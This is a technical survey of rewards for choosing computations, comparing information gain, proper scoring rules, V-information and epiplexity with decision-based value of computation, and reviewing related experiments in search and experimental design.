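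A network might report 90/10 on a yes-or-no question when the exact posterior is 50/50, then compute for longer and correct its report to 50/50. The programmer's beliefs also go from 90/10 to 50/50 after a warning, but her original 90/10, unlike the network's, was correct given what she knew.

The correction raises the entropy from 0.469 to 1 bit, so the realised drop is −0.531 bits. The divergence of the exact posterior from the report falls from 0.737 bits to zero, so the closeness reward is +0.737 bits.

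The correction lowers the realised score by 0.848 bits if the answer the network favoured is true, and raises it by 2.322 bits if the other answer is true. The two answers are equally likely under the exact posterior, so the average change is +0.737 bits, the same as the closeness reward.

The expected gain depends on the probabilities the network assigned to the computation's possible results. If, like the programmer, it assigned a 20% chance to the correction and an 80% chance to becoming certain, the expected gain was 0.269 bits. If it assigned no chance to its 90/10 estimate changing, the expected gain was zero, which gave no reason to run the computation that would correct the estimate.

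The realised score agrees with the closeness reward on average because the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. If the true answer has distribution p and the network reports q, its average score is

Σ p(θ) log₂ q(θ) = −H[p] − D(p ‖ q)

The network can't change H[p], so it can improve the average only by reducing the divergence, and the best possible report is p itself. This also connects EPIG with accuracy. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that, for classification, maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the expected logarithmic loss on future inputs, where the expectation uses the model's own probabilities.

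Another proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. When both answers are equally likely, the correction from 90/10 to 50/50 also lowers the average Brier loss, from 0.82 to 0.5. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses a Brier version of the entropy identity, in which the expected squared movement of an exact posterior equals the expected fall in its Brier loss. The programmer's expected loss falls by 0.08, from 0.18 before the check to 0.1 after it. Her expected squared movement is also 0.08 (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.02).

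The realised score is noisy. It penalises the correction in the example half the time, so a learning algorithm needs many questions to detect that such corrections raise the score on average. The closeness reward avoids this noise, but it requires exact posteriors, which are usually available only for small problems.

The closeness reward also depends on the model that defines the exact posterior. If the favoured answer is true in 90% of such cases, the network's original report was better than the "exact" one, and the correction lowers its average score by 0.531 bits. Rainforth and colleagues similarly argue that the EIG can only be as good as the model's match to the process that produces the data.

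### Why a reward for certainty favours overconfidence

The realised drop in entropy is the easiest of the four rewards to calculate because it uses only the network's own reports. For the same reason, it does not depend on whether those reports are right. In the 90/10 example, the network gets −0.531 bits for the correction, 0 bits for keeping its report, and +0.469 bits for claiming to be 100% certain of either answer.

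Proper scores rank these options in the opposite order. The average Brier loss is 0.5 for the corrected report, 0.82 for 90/10 and 1 for complete certainty. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a network that is certain and wrong, which would happen half the time here.

A reward for certainty can also distort the choice of computations in a network that reports its beliefs sincerely. Suppose the network starts at 50/50, and an argument that favours one answer by 9 to 1 correctly takes it to 90/10. The network then counts the same argument again as new evidence. Its odds rise to 81 to 1 and its entropy falls to 0.095 bits, so it receives another 0.374 bits of reward, even though its average logarithmic score falls by 0.183 bits.

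An exact Bayesian reasoner would recognise the repetition and keep its report at 90/10. Its realised drop in entropy also equals the EIG on average, so the two rewards are equivalent in the long run. Approximate reasoners have neither guarantee. A network that mistakes the repeated argument for new evidence may also predict a positive EIG from it, so rewarding expected instead of realised gain does not remove the problem. This matters in practice because, as Bickford Smith and colleagues note, people often use BALD with neural networks that do not update by Bayes' rule.

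These calculations show which reports and computations the reward favours. How overconfident a particular network becomes also depends on how it is trained, including whether anything else penalises errors.

### Logical omniscience

The network used no new data when it corrected itself from 90/10 to 50/50. The laws of probability do not allow for such a correction, because they require a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would already know that 8,051 is not prime, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. Testing the number would therefore have an EIG of zero, as would any other deterministic computation on data the reasoner already has.

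The corresponding result in information theory is the data processing inequality, which holds for any function t of the data X and any other variable Y:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of the other. Finzi and colleagues use the chess program AlphaZero to illustrate how strange this can seem. AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so according to Shannon's theory the program gained almost no information from its training.

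If every deterministic computation has an EIG of zero, EIG can't help a reasoner choose among them. The usual remedy, as in the models of Hay and colleagues and of Horvitz and colleagues, is to treat the result of a computation as uncertain until the reasoner runs it. The field of probabilistic numerics applies the same approach to numerical problems. For example, it treats the value of an integral as unknown, and each evaluation of the function as an observation that narrows the range of likely values. Work on logical uncertainty extends the approach to mathematical statements in general.

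About one in nine whole numbers near 8,051 is prime. A reasoner who knows only this has an entropy of 0.503 bits about whether 8,051 is prime, so a complete test has an expected information gain (EIG) of the same amount. Checking whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number is quicker. Only 4/15 of whole numbers pass this check, including every prime of this size, so a number that passes has a 5/12 chance of being prime. The check has an EIG of 0.242 bits. But 8,051 passes, which raises the reasoner's entropy to 0.980 bits. A reward for realised certainty would therefore penalise the check, even though the arithmetic is correct.

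One weakness of this approach is that the reasoner's starting probability depends on what it has noticed. For example, noticing that 8,051 is odd raises that probability to about two in nine, which increases the EIG of the complete test from 0.503 to 0.764 bits. Another weakness is that the EIG, like the VOC, can be negative unless the possible new beliefs average out to the old ones.

The realised score and the closeness reward do not have this difficulty, because they compare two reports regardless of what caused the change between them. The network's correction provided no Shannon information, but its average reward was 0.737 bits under either measure. Neither reward can be calculated until the computation is over, so a system choosing a computation still has to predict how much that computation will improve the report, for example from experience with similar computations.

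### Information that a bounded reasoner can use

Another solution is to change the definition of information so that it depends on who is using it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set of models, V, that an observer is able to use. The V-entropy of a variable Y is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any model in V can achieve when predicting Y. The V-information that X provides about Y is the amount by which seeing X lowers that loss:

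I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible model, V-information is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore X, so V-information is never negative.

Suppose X consists of two fair bits and Y is whether they are equal. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But if every model in V can use only one of the bits, no model can do better than chance, and the V-information is zero. If a computation compares the bits and stores the result in place of one of them, the V-information rises to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost none of it until someone decrypts the message.

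Xu and colleagues describe such computations as creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) is more cautious and says that processing creates no information, but only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about the word "information", since V-information can increase under both accounts.

A rise in V-information is an improvement in the best average logarithmic score the observer can achieve, so rewarding it rewards accuracy. V-information is never negative on average, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that its value in a single case is negative if the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. V-information is easier to estimate than Shannon information in high dimensions, because one can train models from V on a sample of cases. The estimate is reliable if the sample is large and the models are not too flexible.

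Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits the computation needed to use a model but not the computation needed to find it. The best model in V might be one that no realistic amount of training could produce. Their own measure uses a single time limit, T, for both. Among all the programs that can predict the data X within this limit, it selects the one that minimises

(length of the program in bits) + (average bits needed to encode X using its predictions)

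The program's length is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The encoding term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer. When a pseudorandom generator expands a seed of k bits into n bits, the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly n − k bits, but the epiplexity hardly changes.

Finzi and colleagues tested the distinction on cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to a simple rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models learned this quickly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity low. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and epiplexity was high. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess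 games written with either the moves or the final position first. The position-first version had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and considerably better at judging who was winning.

These results support epiplexity as a measure of how much a model can learn from data. But it would be an awkward reward for choosing computations because it has no target, and Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a particular task.

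Epiplexity can also fall when a model's understanding improves. In another experiment with rule 54, models with limited computation learned an increasingly complicated collection of patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the steps one at a time became the better choice, probably because it had learned the simple rule. Epiplexity then dropped sharply, so a reward for epiplexity would have penalised the discovery. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data.

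Epiplexity is also hard to estimate. The simpler of the two main methods uses the area under a model's training curve and above its final loss, and the more rigorous one typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) observes that neither method naturally gives an easily computed signal for each batch of data, which a network would need to train directly on epiplexity.

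## When the two kinds of reward agree and when they conflict

An information reward is a decision-quality reward for a reasoner whose final act is to report a probability distribution under logarithmic loss. In that case, the computation expected to improve the report most is also the one with the highest expected information gain. For other decisions, the two rewards generally give different rankings of computations.

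### Reporting a probability distribution

Let Z be the target and p the reasoner's current beliefs about it. The reasoner may report any distribution q, and its loss is −log q(z) if the true value is z. By the earlier formula for the logarithmic score, its expected loss is H[p] + D(p ‖ q), which is lowest when it reports p itself. The Bayes risk of this decision, meaning the expected loss of the best available choice, is therefore the entropy H[p].

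A computation with result y changes the best report to the updated beliefs, whose expected loss is their own entropy. The myopic VOC is the average fall in Bayes risk, so

VOC₁ = H[p(z)] − E( H[p(z | y)] ) = EIG

So if the programmer with the automatic checker has to report the probability of a bug, the check's VOC equals the 0.269 bits she expects to gain from it.

José Bernardo gave this argument for experiments in 1979, and Tuisov proves it for computations when the target is discrete. Bernardo's version also covers continuous targets, where the report is a probability density. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie, 2019) restates his framework and adds the condition that the expected scores must be finite.

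The equivalence extends to whole sequences of computations. For a reasoner that will report at the end, the expected final loss equals its starting entropy minus the total information it expects to gain. Planning several steps ahead to gain information is therefore the same as planning to improve the final report. To decide when to stop, the reasoner still needs to know how much computation a bit of information is worth.

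The proof shows that VOC equals the drop in entropy that the reasoner expects under its own beliefs. It doesn't justify rewarding the drop that actually occurs, because entropy measures the loss only if those beliefs are right on average.

### Other measures of uncertainty

Uncertainty measures other than entropy can also be derived from decision problems. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) let any non-negative number assigned to a belief state serve as its uncertainty, and defined the information in an experiment as the expected decrease in that number. He suggested that when the available actions and their losses are known, the loss function should determine the measure of uncertainty.

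Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of uncertainty valid if, in some decision problem, it equals the expected loss from not knowing the true state. They show that a measure is valid exactly when it is concave and equals zero whenever the reasoner is certain. They present this as a restatement of a well-known result, and *Changes in Utility as Information* credits DeGroot's 1962 paper with discussing the case of finitely many states.

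A yes/no question shows why concavity is necessary. Each action's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the probability p of "yes". The reasoner picks the action with the lowest expected loss at its current p, so its loss follows the lower edge of these lines. That edge is concave because it can bend only downwards. It touches zero at p = 0 and p = 1 if each loss is measured relative to the best action for that state.

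Conversely, any smooth concave curve that is zero at both ends can be turned into a decision. Each tangent to the curve is an action, whose loss is the tangent's height at p = 1 if the answer is "yes" and its height at p = 0 if the answer is "no". A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the best action at p is the tangent that touches the curve there, and its expected loss is the height of the curve. For the curve p(1 − p), the tangent at q has height (1 − q)² at p = 1 and q² at p = 0. These are the squared errors of reporting q, so the decision is to report a probability under the Brier score.

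The theorem assumes a finite number of states, and some measures also require infinite losses. For example, no decision problem with only finite losses has entropy as its Bayes risk, because the entropy curve becomes vertical at both ends.

Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, claim that half of the theorem is false. They construct a concave function over three outcomes that has no tangent at a belief giving one outcome zero probability, so no action with finite losses could be best there, though an action with an infinite loss in that outcome alone could be. Frankel and Kamenica allow such actions, but Corrao and colleagues leave them out of their restatement. The original theorem therefore seems to survive this objection.

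Some plausible rewards fail the test. For example, rewarding a computation for the distance it moves the reasoner's probability gives a larger average reward for reaching the same answer in two steps than in one. Starting from 50%, a computation that settles a yes/no question moves the probability by 0.5. Suppose the reasoner instead goes first to 90% or 10%, a move of 0.4, and then settles the question. The second move is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.9 with probability 0.1, or 0.18 on average, so the total is 0.58. Rewarding the squared distance avoids this problem. The single step earns 0.25, and the two steps earn 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 on average.

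Frankel and Kamenica prove that the value of information in a decision problem is never a metric (a distance in the mathematical sense). They also consider a seller who is paid each time he reveals something that changes a buyer's beliefs. Among payment rules that are never negative and pay nothing when beliefs stay the same, the valid measures of information are exactly those that never give the seller a reason to delay. This property is also useful in a reward for computing, since a reasoner should not earn more reward by dividing its work into smaller pieces.

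A reward derived from a decision problem can still choose poor experiments. Prangle and colleagues extend Bernardo's argument from the logarithmic score to any strictly proper score, meaning one for which the reporter's actual beliefs are the only best report. One such score, the Hyvärinen score, uses only the slope of the reported density. Maximising the resulting reward leads to experiments that are quick to calculate but sometimes poor, such as taking every measurement at the same moment. They attribute this to the reward, which can favour learning one combination of the unknown parameters precisely while neglecting the rest. Expressing the same parameters in different terms can also change which experiment is chosen.

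### Building stakes into an honest score

For a yes/no question, a score corresponds to a specific set of decisions. In a *threshold decision*, the reasoner acts if the probability of some event is above r and does nothing if it is below. Acting when the event does not happen has a loss of r, and failing to act when it does happen has a loss of 1 − r. At probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)r for acting and p(1 − r) for not acting, and the two are equal at p = r. The threshold therefore reflects how bad one error is relative to the other. If missing the event is nine times as bad as a false alarm, r is 0.1.

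Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines someone who is 30% confident that it will rain. She may later have to decide whether to take an umbrella, whether to drive instead of walking, or whether to accept a bet, but doesn't yet know which. She can still evaluate her 30% confidence by averaging the losses it would lead to in all the decisions she might face.

Let w(r) be the weight on decisions with threshold r. Someone who reports a probability of x will act in every decision with a threshold below x and in none with a threshold above it. If the event happens, the losses come from the thresholds above x, and if it doesn't, they come from those below:

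Loss if yes = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − r) w(r) dr

Loss if no = ∫₀ˣ r w(r) dr

With equal weight on every threshold, w(r) = 1, the losses are (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2, which give the squared-error score up to a constant factor. With w(r) = 1/(r(1 − r)), they are −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which give the logarithmic score.

Any score built this way is proper. Someone who believes p and reports x makes the wrong choice in exactly the decisions whose thresholds lie between p and x, and each wrong choice adds |p − r| to the expected loss. The total penalty for misreporting is therefore

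∫ |p − r| w(r) dr, taken between p and x

This is never negative, and it is positive if there is any weight between p and x. An honest report is best whatever the weights are.

Schervish (1989) proves the converse in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. Subject to a continuity condition, every proper score for a single yes/no event is a weighted mixture of threshold decisions, apart from constants that the report can't affect. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, notes that Schervish's single integral covers left-continuous scores, which don't jump as the report approaches a value from below, and that other scores need a countable sum of integrals. Pruss's formula needs no continuity assumption. It shows that a designer can choose almost any rule for scoring reports when the event happens, as long as higher probabilities never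 score worse. That choice determines the rule for when the event doesn't happen, up to a constant and a possible extra penalty for reporting certainty. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof of Schervish's result under stronger assumptions.

Frankel and Kamenica prove the matching result for decisions. When there are only two possible states, every decision problem has the same Bayes risk as some weighted collection of threshold decisions. One of their examples has three actions, one suited to each state and one compromise. The best action changes at probabilities of 8/17 and 4/7, so the problem is equivalent to two threshold decisions, with weights of 17/12 and 7/12.

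Stakes weighting means counting some errors as worse than others. Suppose the decision about the ventilator has a threshold of about 20%. A designer could start with the squared-error score, which weights all thresholds equally, and add 10 to the weight of every threshold between 10% and 30%. Reporting 15% when the right figure is 25% then has a penalty of 0.055, compared with 0.005 for reporting 65% instead of 75%. The two errors are the same size, but only the first could lead to the wrong decision about the ventilator. The assistant still does best by reporting the probability it believes. The same method could suit a guardrail that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit.

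Some natural measures of accuracy lack this property. In Levinstein's example, someone will draw a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. If the score is the total absolute error, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has an error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while a person who gives every colour a probability of zero has an error of only 1. A network trained on this score would learn to report probabilities that cannot be right.

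Schervish's result covers one yes/no event at a time. For several statements, a designer can add up a separate score for each, and the total still favours honest reports. Levinstein expects that a practical person's overall score will usually combine different scores for different statements, because different decisions depend on them.

The weights also show which decisions an information reward implicitly prioritises. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, and its weights grow without limit towards 0 and 1. Frankel and Kamenica place it in a family with weights (r(1 − r))^γ, where γ = 0 gives the squared-error score and γ = −1 the logarithmic one. For any γ above −1, the total weight is finite, so the weights can be scaled to give the probabilities of facing each decision. At γ = −1 the total is infinite, so a reward for bits gives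 far more weight to decisions with very lopsided stakes than any such probabilities could.

As a result, two rewards for accuracy can disagree. Suppose a reasoner can run only one of two computations. The first would move the probability of "yes" on one question from 50% to either 70% or 30%. The second would settle another question, where "yes" currently has a probability of 2%.

| Computation | Fall in entropy | Fall in Brier loss |
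|---|---|---|
| Move 50% to 70% or 30% | 0.119 bits | 0.080 |
| Settle a 2% question | 0.141 bits | 0.039 |

The logarithmic score ranks settling the 2% question higher, while the Brier score ranks the other computation higher. Both scores are proper, meaning they reward honest probability reports, so honesty is not a reason to prefer either ranking. Which score to use depends on how much it matters to distinguish a probability of 2% from zero.

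The programmer's checker shows how the VOCs of individual decisions combine into an information gain. Suppose that she will inspect the program by hand if the probability of a bug is above r. Before the check, that probability is 10%. A warning raises it to 50%, and no warning lowers it to zero. If r is 0.5 or more, she would not inspect whatever the result, so the VOC is zero. If r is between 0.1 and 0.5, she would inspect only after a warning, and the VOC is 0.1 − 0.2r. If r is below 0.1, she would inspect without the check, so the absence of a warning would save her an inspection, and the VOC is 0.8r. Multiplying each VOC by 1/(r(1 − r)) and integrating over all thresholds gives the information gain, which is 0.186 nats, or 0.269 bits. Because the gain is a weighted sum over many possible decisions, a programmer who faces only one of them may get nothing from the check.

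### When the choice of reward does not matter

Some computations are better than others for every decision. In 1951, David Blackwell compared experiments without assuming any particular decision or starting beliefs. By his definition, computation A is at least as informative as computation B if someone with A's result could simulate B's by adding random noise, without knowing the true state.

For example, one simulation might answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and another 60% of the time. Reversing the first simulation's answer at random one time in three makes it correct 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time. The first simulation is therefore more informative in Blackwell's sense.

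A is therefore worth at least as much as B in every decision problem, whatever the actions and losses, because a reasoner that has A's result can add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with B's. Information gain is the VOC of one such decision, so it must also rank A at least as high as B. For a 50/50 question, the gain is 0.278 bits from the 80% simulation and 0.029 bits from the 60% one.

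Frankel and Kamenica express the relation in terms of beliefs. The possible beliefs after A have the same average as those after B but are more spread out. Every valid measure of uncertainty is concave, and spreading beliefs around a fixed average cannot raise the average of a concave function, so expected uncertainty is no higher after A than after B.

In many practical cases, one computation includes another. Ten runs of a simulation contain the results of the first five, and a complete proof search contains everything a shorter search would find. In such cases, the two kinds of reward can't rank the computations in opposite orders if we ignore the time and resources they use. They can still differ on whether the longer computation is worth running. Any check is more informative than no check, but a programmer with a decision threshold of 0.5 should not spend any time on one that will leave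 her probability at either 50% or zero, because neither result would give her a reason to change her decision.

Blackwell also proved the converse, that if A is not at least as informative as B in his sense, B is strictly better for some decision. This usually happens when two computations are good at different things. For example, the programmer's checker catches every bug but raises some false alarms, while a strict checker catches half the bugs and never raises a false alarm. A warning from the strict checker makes her certain there is a bug, and the absence of a warning lowers the probability from 10% to 5.3%.

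| Measure | Checker that catches every bug | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.269 bits | 0.186 bits |
| VOC if she must say "bug" or "no bug" and either error costs 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| VOC with an inspection threshold of 2% | 0.016 | 0 |

If the programmer only has to say whether there is a bug, the checker that catches every bug doesn't help her. She can answer "no bug" without it and be right 90% of the time, and she does no better with it, because even after a warning a bug is no more likely than not. The strict checker raises her accuracy to 95%. Now suppose she has to decide whether to inspect the program, and missing a bug is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, so she inspects whenever the chance of a bug is above 2%. She would then inspect the program whatever the strict checker reported, and only the checker that catches every bug could save her an inspection.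 Information gain is also higher for that checker, so it agrees with the inspection decision but not with the yes/no answer about which checker is better.

Feldman's *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments* studies comparisons that use a single measure of uncertainty. One experiment ranks at least as high as another if, whatever the starting beliefs, it leaves no more expected uncertainty on that measure. Each measure has its own ordering. Even with one measure, the ordering is partial, because for some pairs of experiments the starting beliefs determine which one leaves less expected uncertainty.

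### How far the rankings can diverge

Tuisov constructs a counterexample in which it does not help the reasoner to seek information only about which final decision is best. This narrower target is meant to exclude information about irrelevant variables.

In Tuisov's example, the reasoner must guess two independent bits, X and W. X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and W has a 10% chance of being 1. The loss is 0.02 for guessing X wrong and 1 for guessing W wrong. Tuisov divides both losses by 1.02 so that the largest possible total is 1. The best final decision is to guess the true values of both bits, so information about the bits is information about the best decision. The reasoner can run one of two computations with equal costs, each revealing one bit.

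| Computation | Information gain | Chance that the guess is wrong without it | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal X | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.02/1.02 = 0.0098 |
| Reveal W | 0.469 bits | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1/1.02 = 0.098 |

A reasoner that maximizes information gain reveals X, even though X's VOC is a tenth of W's. Revealing X lowers the expected loss from 0.108 to 0.098, while revealing W lowers it to 0.0098.

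The ratio of the two VOCs can be arbitrarily small. Let ε be the loss for X before scaling, and let q < 1/2 be the probability that W is 1. The two VOCs are ε/(2(1 + ε)) and q/(1 + ε), so their ratio is ε/(2q). With q fixed at 0.1, reducing ε from 0.02 to 0.0002 reduces the ratio from 1/10 to 1/1,000. The information gains don't change, because they depend only on the probabilities of the bits.

The absolute difference can also be large. If q is 0.49 and ε is close to zero, revealing W is worth about 0.49, nearly half the largest possible loss, while revealing X is worth almost nothing. Information gain is still higher for X, by 0.0003 bits.

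These losses matter only if the reasoner can't run both computations. If it has enough time for both, their order doesn't matter, and either reward leads to the same final decision. The counterexample therefore applies to reasoners with tight budgets, which are the ones that need a rule for choosing computations.

Tuisov observes that an information reward does not reflect the difference in stakes unless the target and the scoring rule encode it. One way to encode it is to score a separate report on each bit and multiply the logarithmic loss for X by 0.02, which keeps honest reports optimal. Revealing X then earns 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 and revealing W earns 0.469, so W has the higher reward. This corrects the ranking but does not reproduce the VOCs, because the rewards are in a ratio of about 1 to 23 and the VOCs are in a ratio of 1 to 10. Someone must also supply the 0.02, which is the kind of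 input that an information reward was supposed to avoid.

### What a small information gain rules out

A high information gain guarantees nothing about a decision, but a sufficiently low one limits how much the decision can improve. Suppose that the loss depends only on the decision and the target Z, and always lies between 0 and L_max. Tuisov proves that

VOC₁ ≤ L_max √(I/2)

where I is the information gain about Z in nats. The proof has three steps.

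1. Let p be the beliefs before the computation and p′ the beliefs after it. Their *total variation distance*, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Moving from p to p′ changes the expected loss of any one decision by at most L_max × TV. The expected loss of the best decision therefore can't change by more than that either.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that TV ≤ √(D/2), where D is the divergence of p′ from p in nats.
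3. The VOC is at most the average of L_max √(D/2) over the possible results. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of D is the information gain I.

In Tuisov's example, L_max is 1. Revealing X has a VOC of 0.0098 and a bound of 0.589, while revealing W has a VOC of 0.098 and a bound of 0.403. The bound is correct in both cases but very loose, and it ranks X above W even though revealing W has the higher VOC. Because the bound rises with information gain, it ranks computations for the same decision in the same order as information gain does.

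In other cases the bound is almost exact. Suppose the reasoner must answer a 50/50 question and loses 1 if it is wrong. A simulation that is right 60% of the time lowers its chance of error from 0.5 to 0.4, so the VOC is 0.1, a tenth of the possible loss. The information gain is only 0.0201 nats, about 3% of a bit, and the bound is √(0.0201/2) = 0.1003. Near a threshold, a computation can be valuable even when it yields little information, so the square root can't be replaced with something proportional to the information.

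The practical use of the bound is to discard computations. If a computation has an information gain of at most 0.0002 nats, its VOC is at most 1% of the largest possible loss, and a reasoner should skip it if it costs more than that. Whether an information gain is small enough to ignore depends on the stakes. If the largest loss is a million dollars, the same computation could still be worth up to $10,000. The bound gives no limit if losses can be infinite, as they can be under the logarithmic score.

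*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that if a decision-maker can always get the most useful information of a given quantity, the value of the information is concave in the quantity, so each extra unit adds no more value than the one before. Reasoners usually have a fixed set of computations instead. In the earlier two-bit example, where B beats A only if both bits are 1, learning one bit provides 1 bit of information but has a myopic VOC of 0. Computing whether both bits are 1 would provide only 0.811 bits but have the full value of 0.6.

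The bound can fail if the target leaves out something that affects the loss. Tuisov warns that knowing which option is best may not determine how much better it is. Suppose A is worth 0 and B is equally likely to be worth 10, −1, 1 or −10. A computation reveals whether B's value is in {10, −1} or {1, −10}. In either case, B still has a 50% chance of being the better option, so the computation gives no information about which option is best. But B is worth 4.5 on average in the first pair and −4.5 in the second. The reasoner would choose B after the first result and A after the second, so the VOC is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. If the target is B's actual value, the information gain is 1 bit and the bound holds.

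The bound also applies only to the value of computing once and then deciding. A computation may be informative only in combination with another, as in the earlier example of two coin flips, where a reasoner that discarded every computation with a low information gain would never look at the first coin. To avoid this, the reasoner can treat a sequence of computations as one and apply the bound to its total information gain.

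## What experiments comparing the rewards have found

In theory, a reasoner that maximises information gain can miss almost all of the value of computing, but few experiments directly measure how much it misses on realistic problems. The main early experiments on choosing computations compared decision-quality rules with bandit rules or with each other, and did not include an information reward. The direct comparisons are recent and come from Bayesian experimental design, where a program chooses measurements instead of computations.

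### Search and metareasoning

Hay and colleagues first studied a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates. Each computation simulates one option. They measured regret, the value of the best option minus that of the chosen one, plus the penalties for computing. Over 1,000 trials at each penalty, the blinkered policy had much lower regret than the other rules. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. UCB1, the bandit rule that UCT applies throughout a game tree, did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule, because it chose the wrong options to simulate.

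In a second test, every rule had the same fixed budget of simulations, so the rules differed only in which simulations they chose. The decision-quality rules here used upper limits on the value of information, which need no prior beliefs about the options. UCB1 had considerably higher regret than these rules at every budget tested.

Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, to use the value of information when choosing which of its possible next moves to simulate. They played it against Pachi's own UCT engine on a 9×9 board. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of 1,000 games. If the two players were equal, chance would rarely move the win rate more than about three percentage points from 50%. Part of the advantage came from stopping early when further simulations had little value and saving the unused ones for later moves. This helped most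 with medium-sized budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were few simulations, and the saved simulations added little when there were many.

Deeper in the tree, the modified program still used UCT. Hay and colleagues explain that simulations there have a different purpose, to estimate a position's value accurately so that the program can choose better at the top. They had no better rule to propose for this.

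Callaway and colleagues tested their learned policy on three problems. The first was the prediction task with two outcomes, where the only decision is when to stop. The policy's average payoff was never more than 5.2% below the optimum, and it was 20% above the myopic rule's on average. The second problem was to choose among two to five options with unknown success rates. The third was to plan a route through a branching tree, where each computation reveals the reward at one point. The table gives the average payoffs after penalties for computing, with the planning payoff divided by the number of moves.

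| Method | Choosing among options | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture of VOC estimates | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | not tested |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The optimal payoff in the options problem was 0.660. For planning, Callaway and colleagues could calculate the optimum only for the two smallest trees, where their policy achieved 98.4% of it. The deep reinforcement learning system learned from the same payoff and had more than five times as many practice episodes, but it did worse than the myopic rule, so a good criterion is not enough if the system can't learn to apply it.

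Callaway and colleagues also simulated the emergency manager's tornado problem. Evacuating a city carries a penalty of 1, and failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit carries a penalty of 20, so she should evacuate whenever the chance of serious damage is above 5%. That chance starts at 10% for every city. One reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 5%, where the two options are equally good, so the first simulation of any city has a myopic VOC of zero. A second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 3.3%, and the expected penalty for not evacuating falls to 2/3, which is 1/3 less than the penalty for evacuating. Both simulations are reassuring with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the pair is worth 0.855 × 1/3 = 0.285.

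The manager had 24 hours and either 10 or 30 cities. She did better with the learned policy than by dividing her simulations equally among the cities, even after Callaway and colleagues deducted the time needed to choose each simulation. Their program chose each simulation in a few milliseconds, while running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The advantage was larger with 30 cities. But they compared the policy only with equal division, so the experiment does not show how much worse the manager would have done by simulating the cities whose fate was least clear.

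In tree-search experiments, Sezener and Dayan compared choosing simulations by VOC with UCT, the value-of-information rule of Hay and colleagues, and two Bayesian search methods. One task used a tree with 128 end points and at most 128 simulations, so a program could sample each end point about once. When the values of the end points were correlated, static VOC gave the lowest regret, partly because it used the correlations, which the tested versions of the other methods could not do. When the values were independent, one of the Bayesian methods did equally well. In a small version of peg solitaire, static VOC did best with few simulations, while dynamic VOC and the other Bayesian method tied for best with many. This fits the definitions, since only dynamic VOC takes later computations into account.

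These results are good evidence that decision-quality rules choose computations better than bandit rules do. None of the programs used information gain, so the results are not evidence for or against it.

### Choosing data for a treatment decision

Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, made one of the first direct comparisons of the two rewards. In it, a doctor has to choose one of four treatments for a new patient and can look up the results of earlier patients, each of whom received one treatment. Huang and colleagues trained a network to choose which results to look up, rewarding it after each lookup for the rise in the highest expected utility among the four treatments. Utility is 1 if the doctor chooses the treatment that is actually best for the patient and 0 otherwise.

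Two of the rival methods used expected information gain (EIG). One chose the result with the highest EIG about the new patient's outcome, and the other chose the result with the highest EIG about which treatment was best. In tests on 100 simulated patients, the network chose the best treatment significantly more often than either method.

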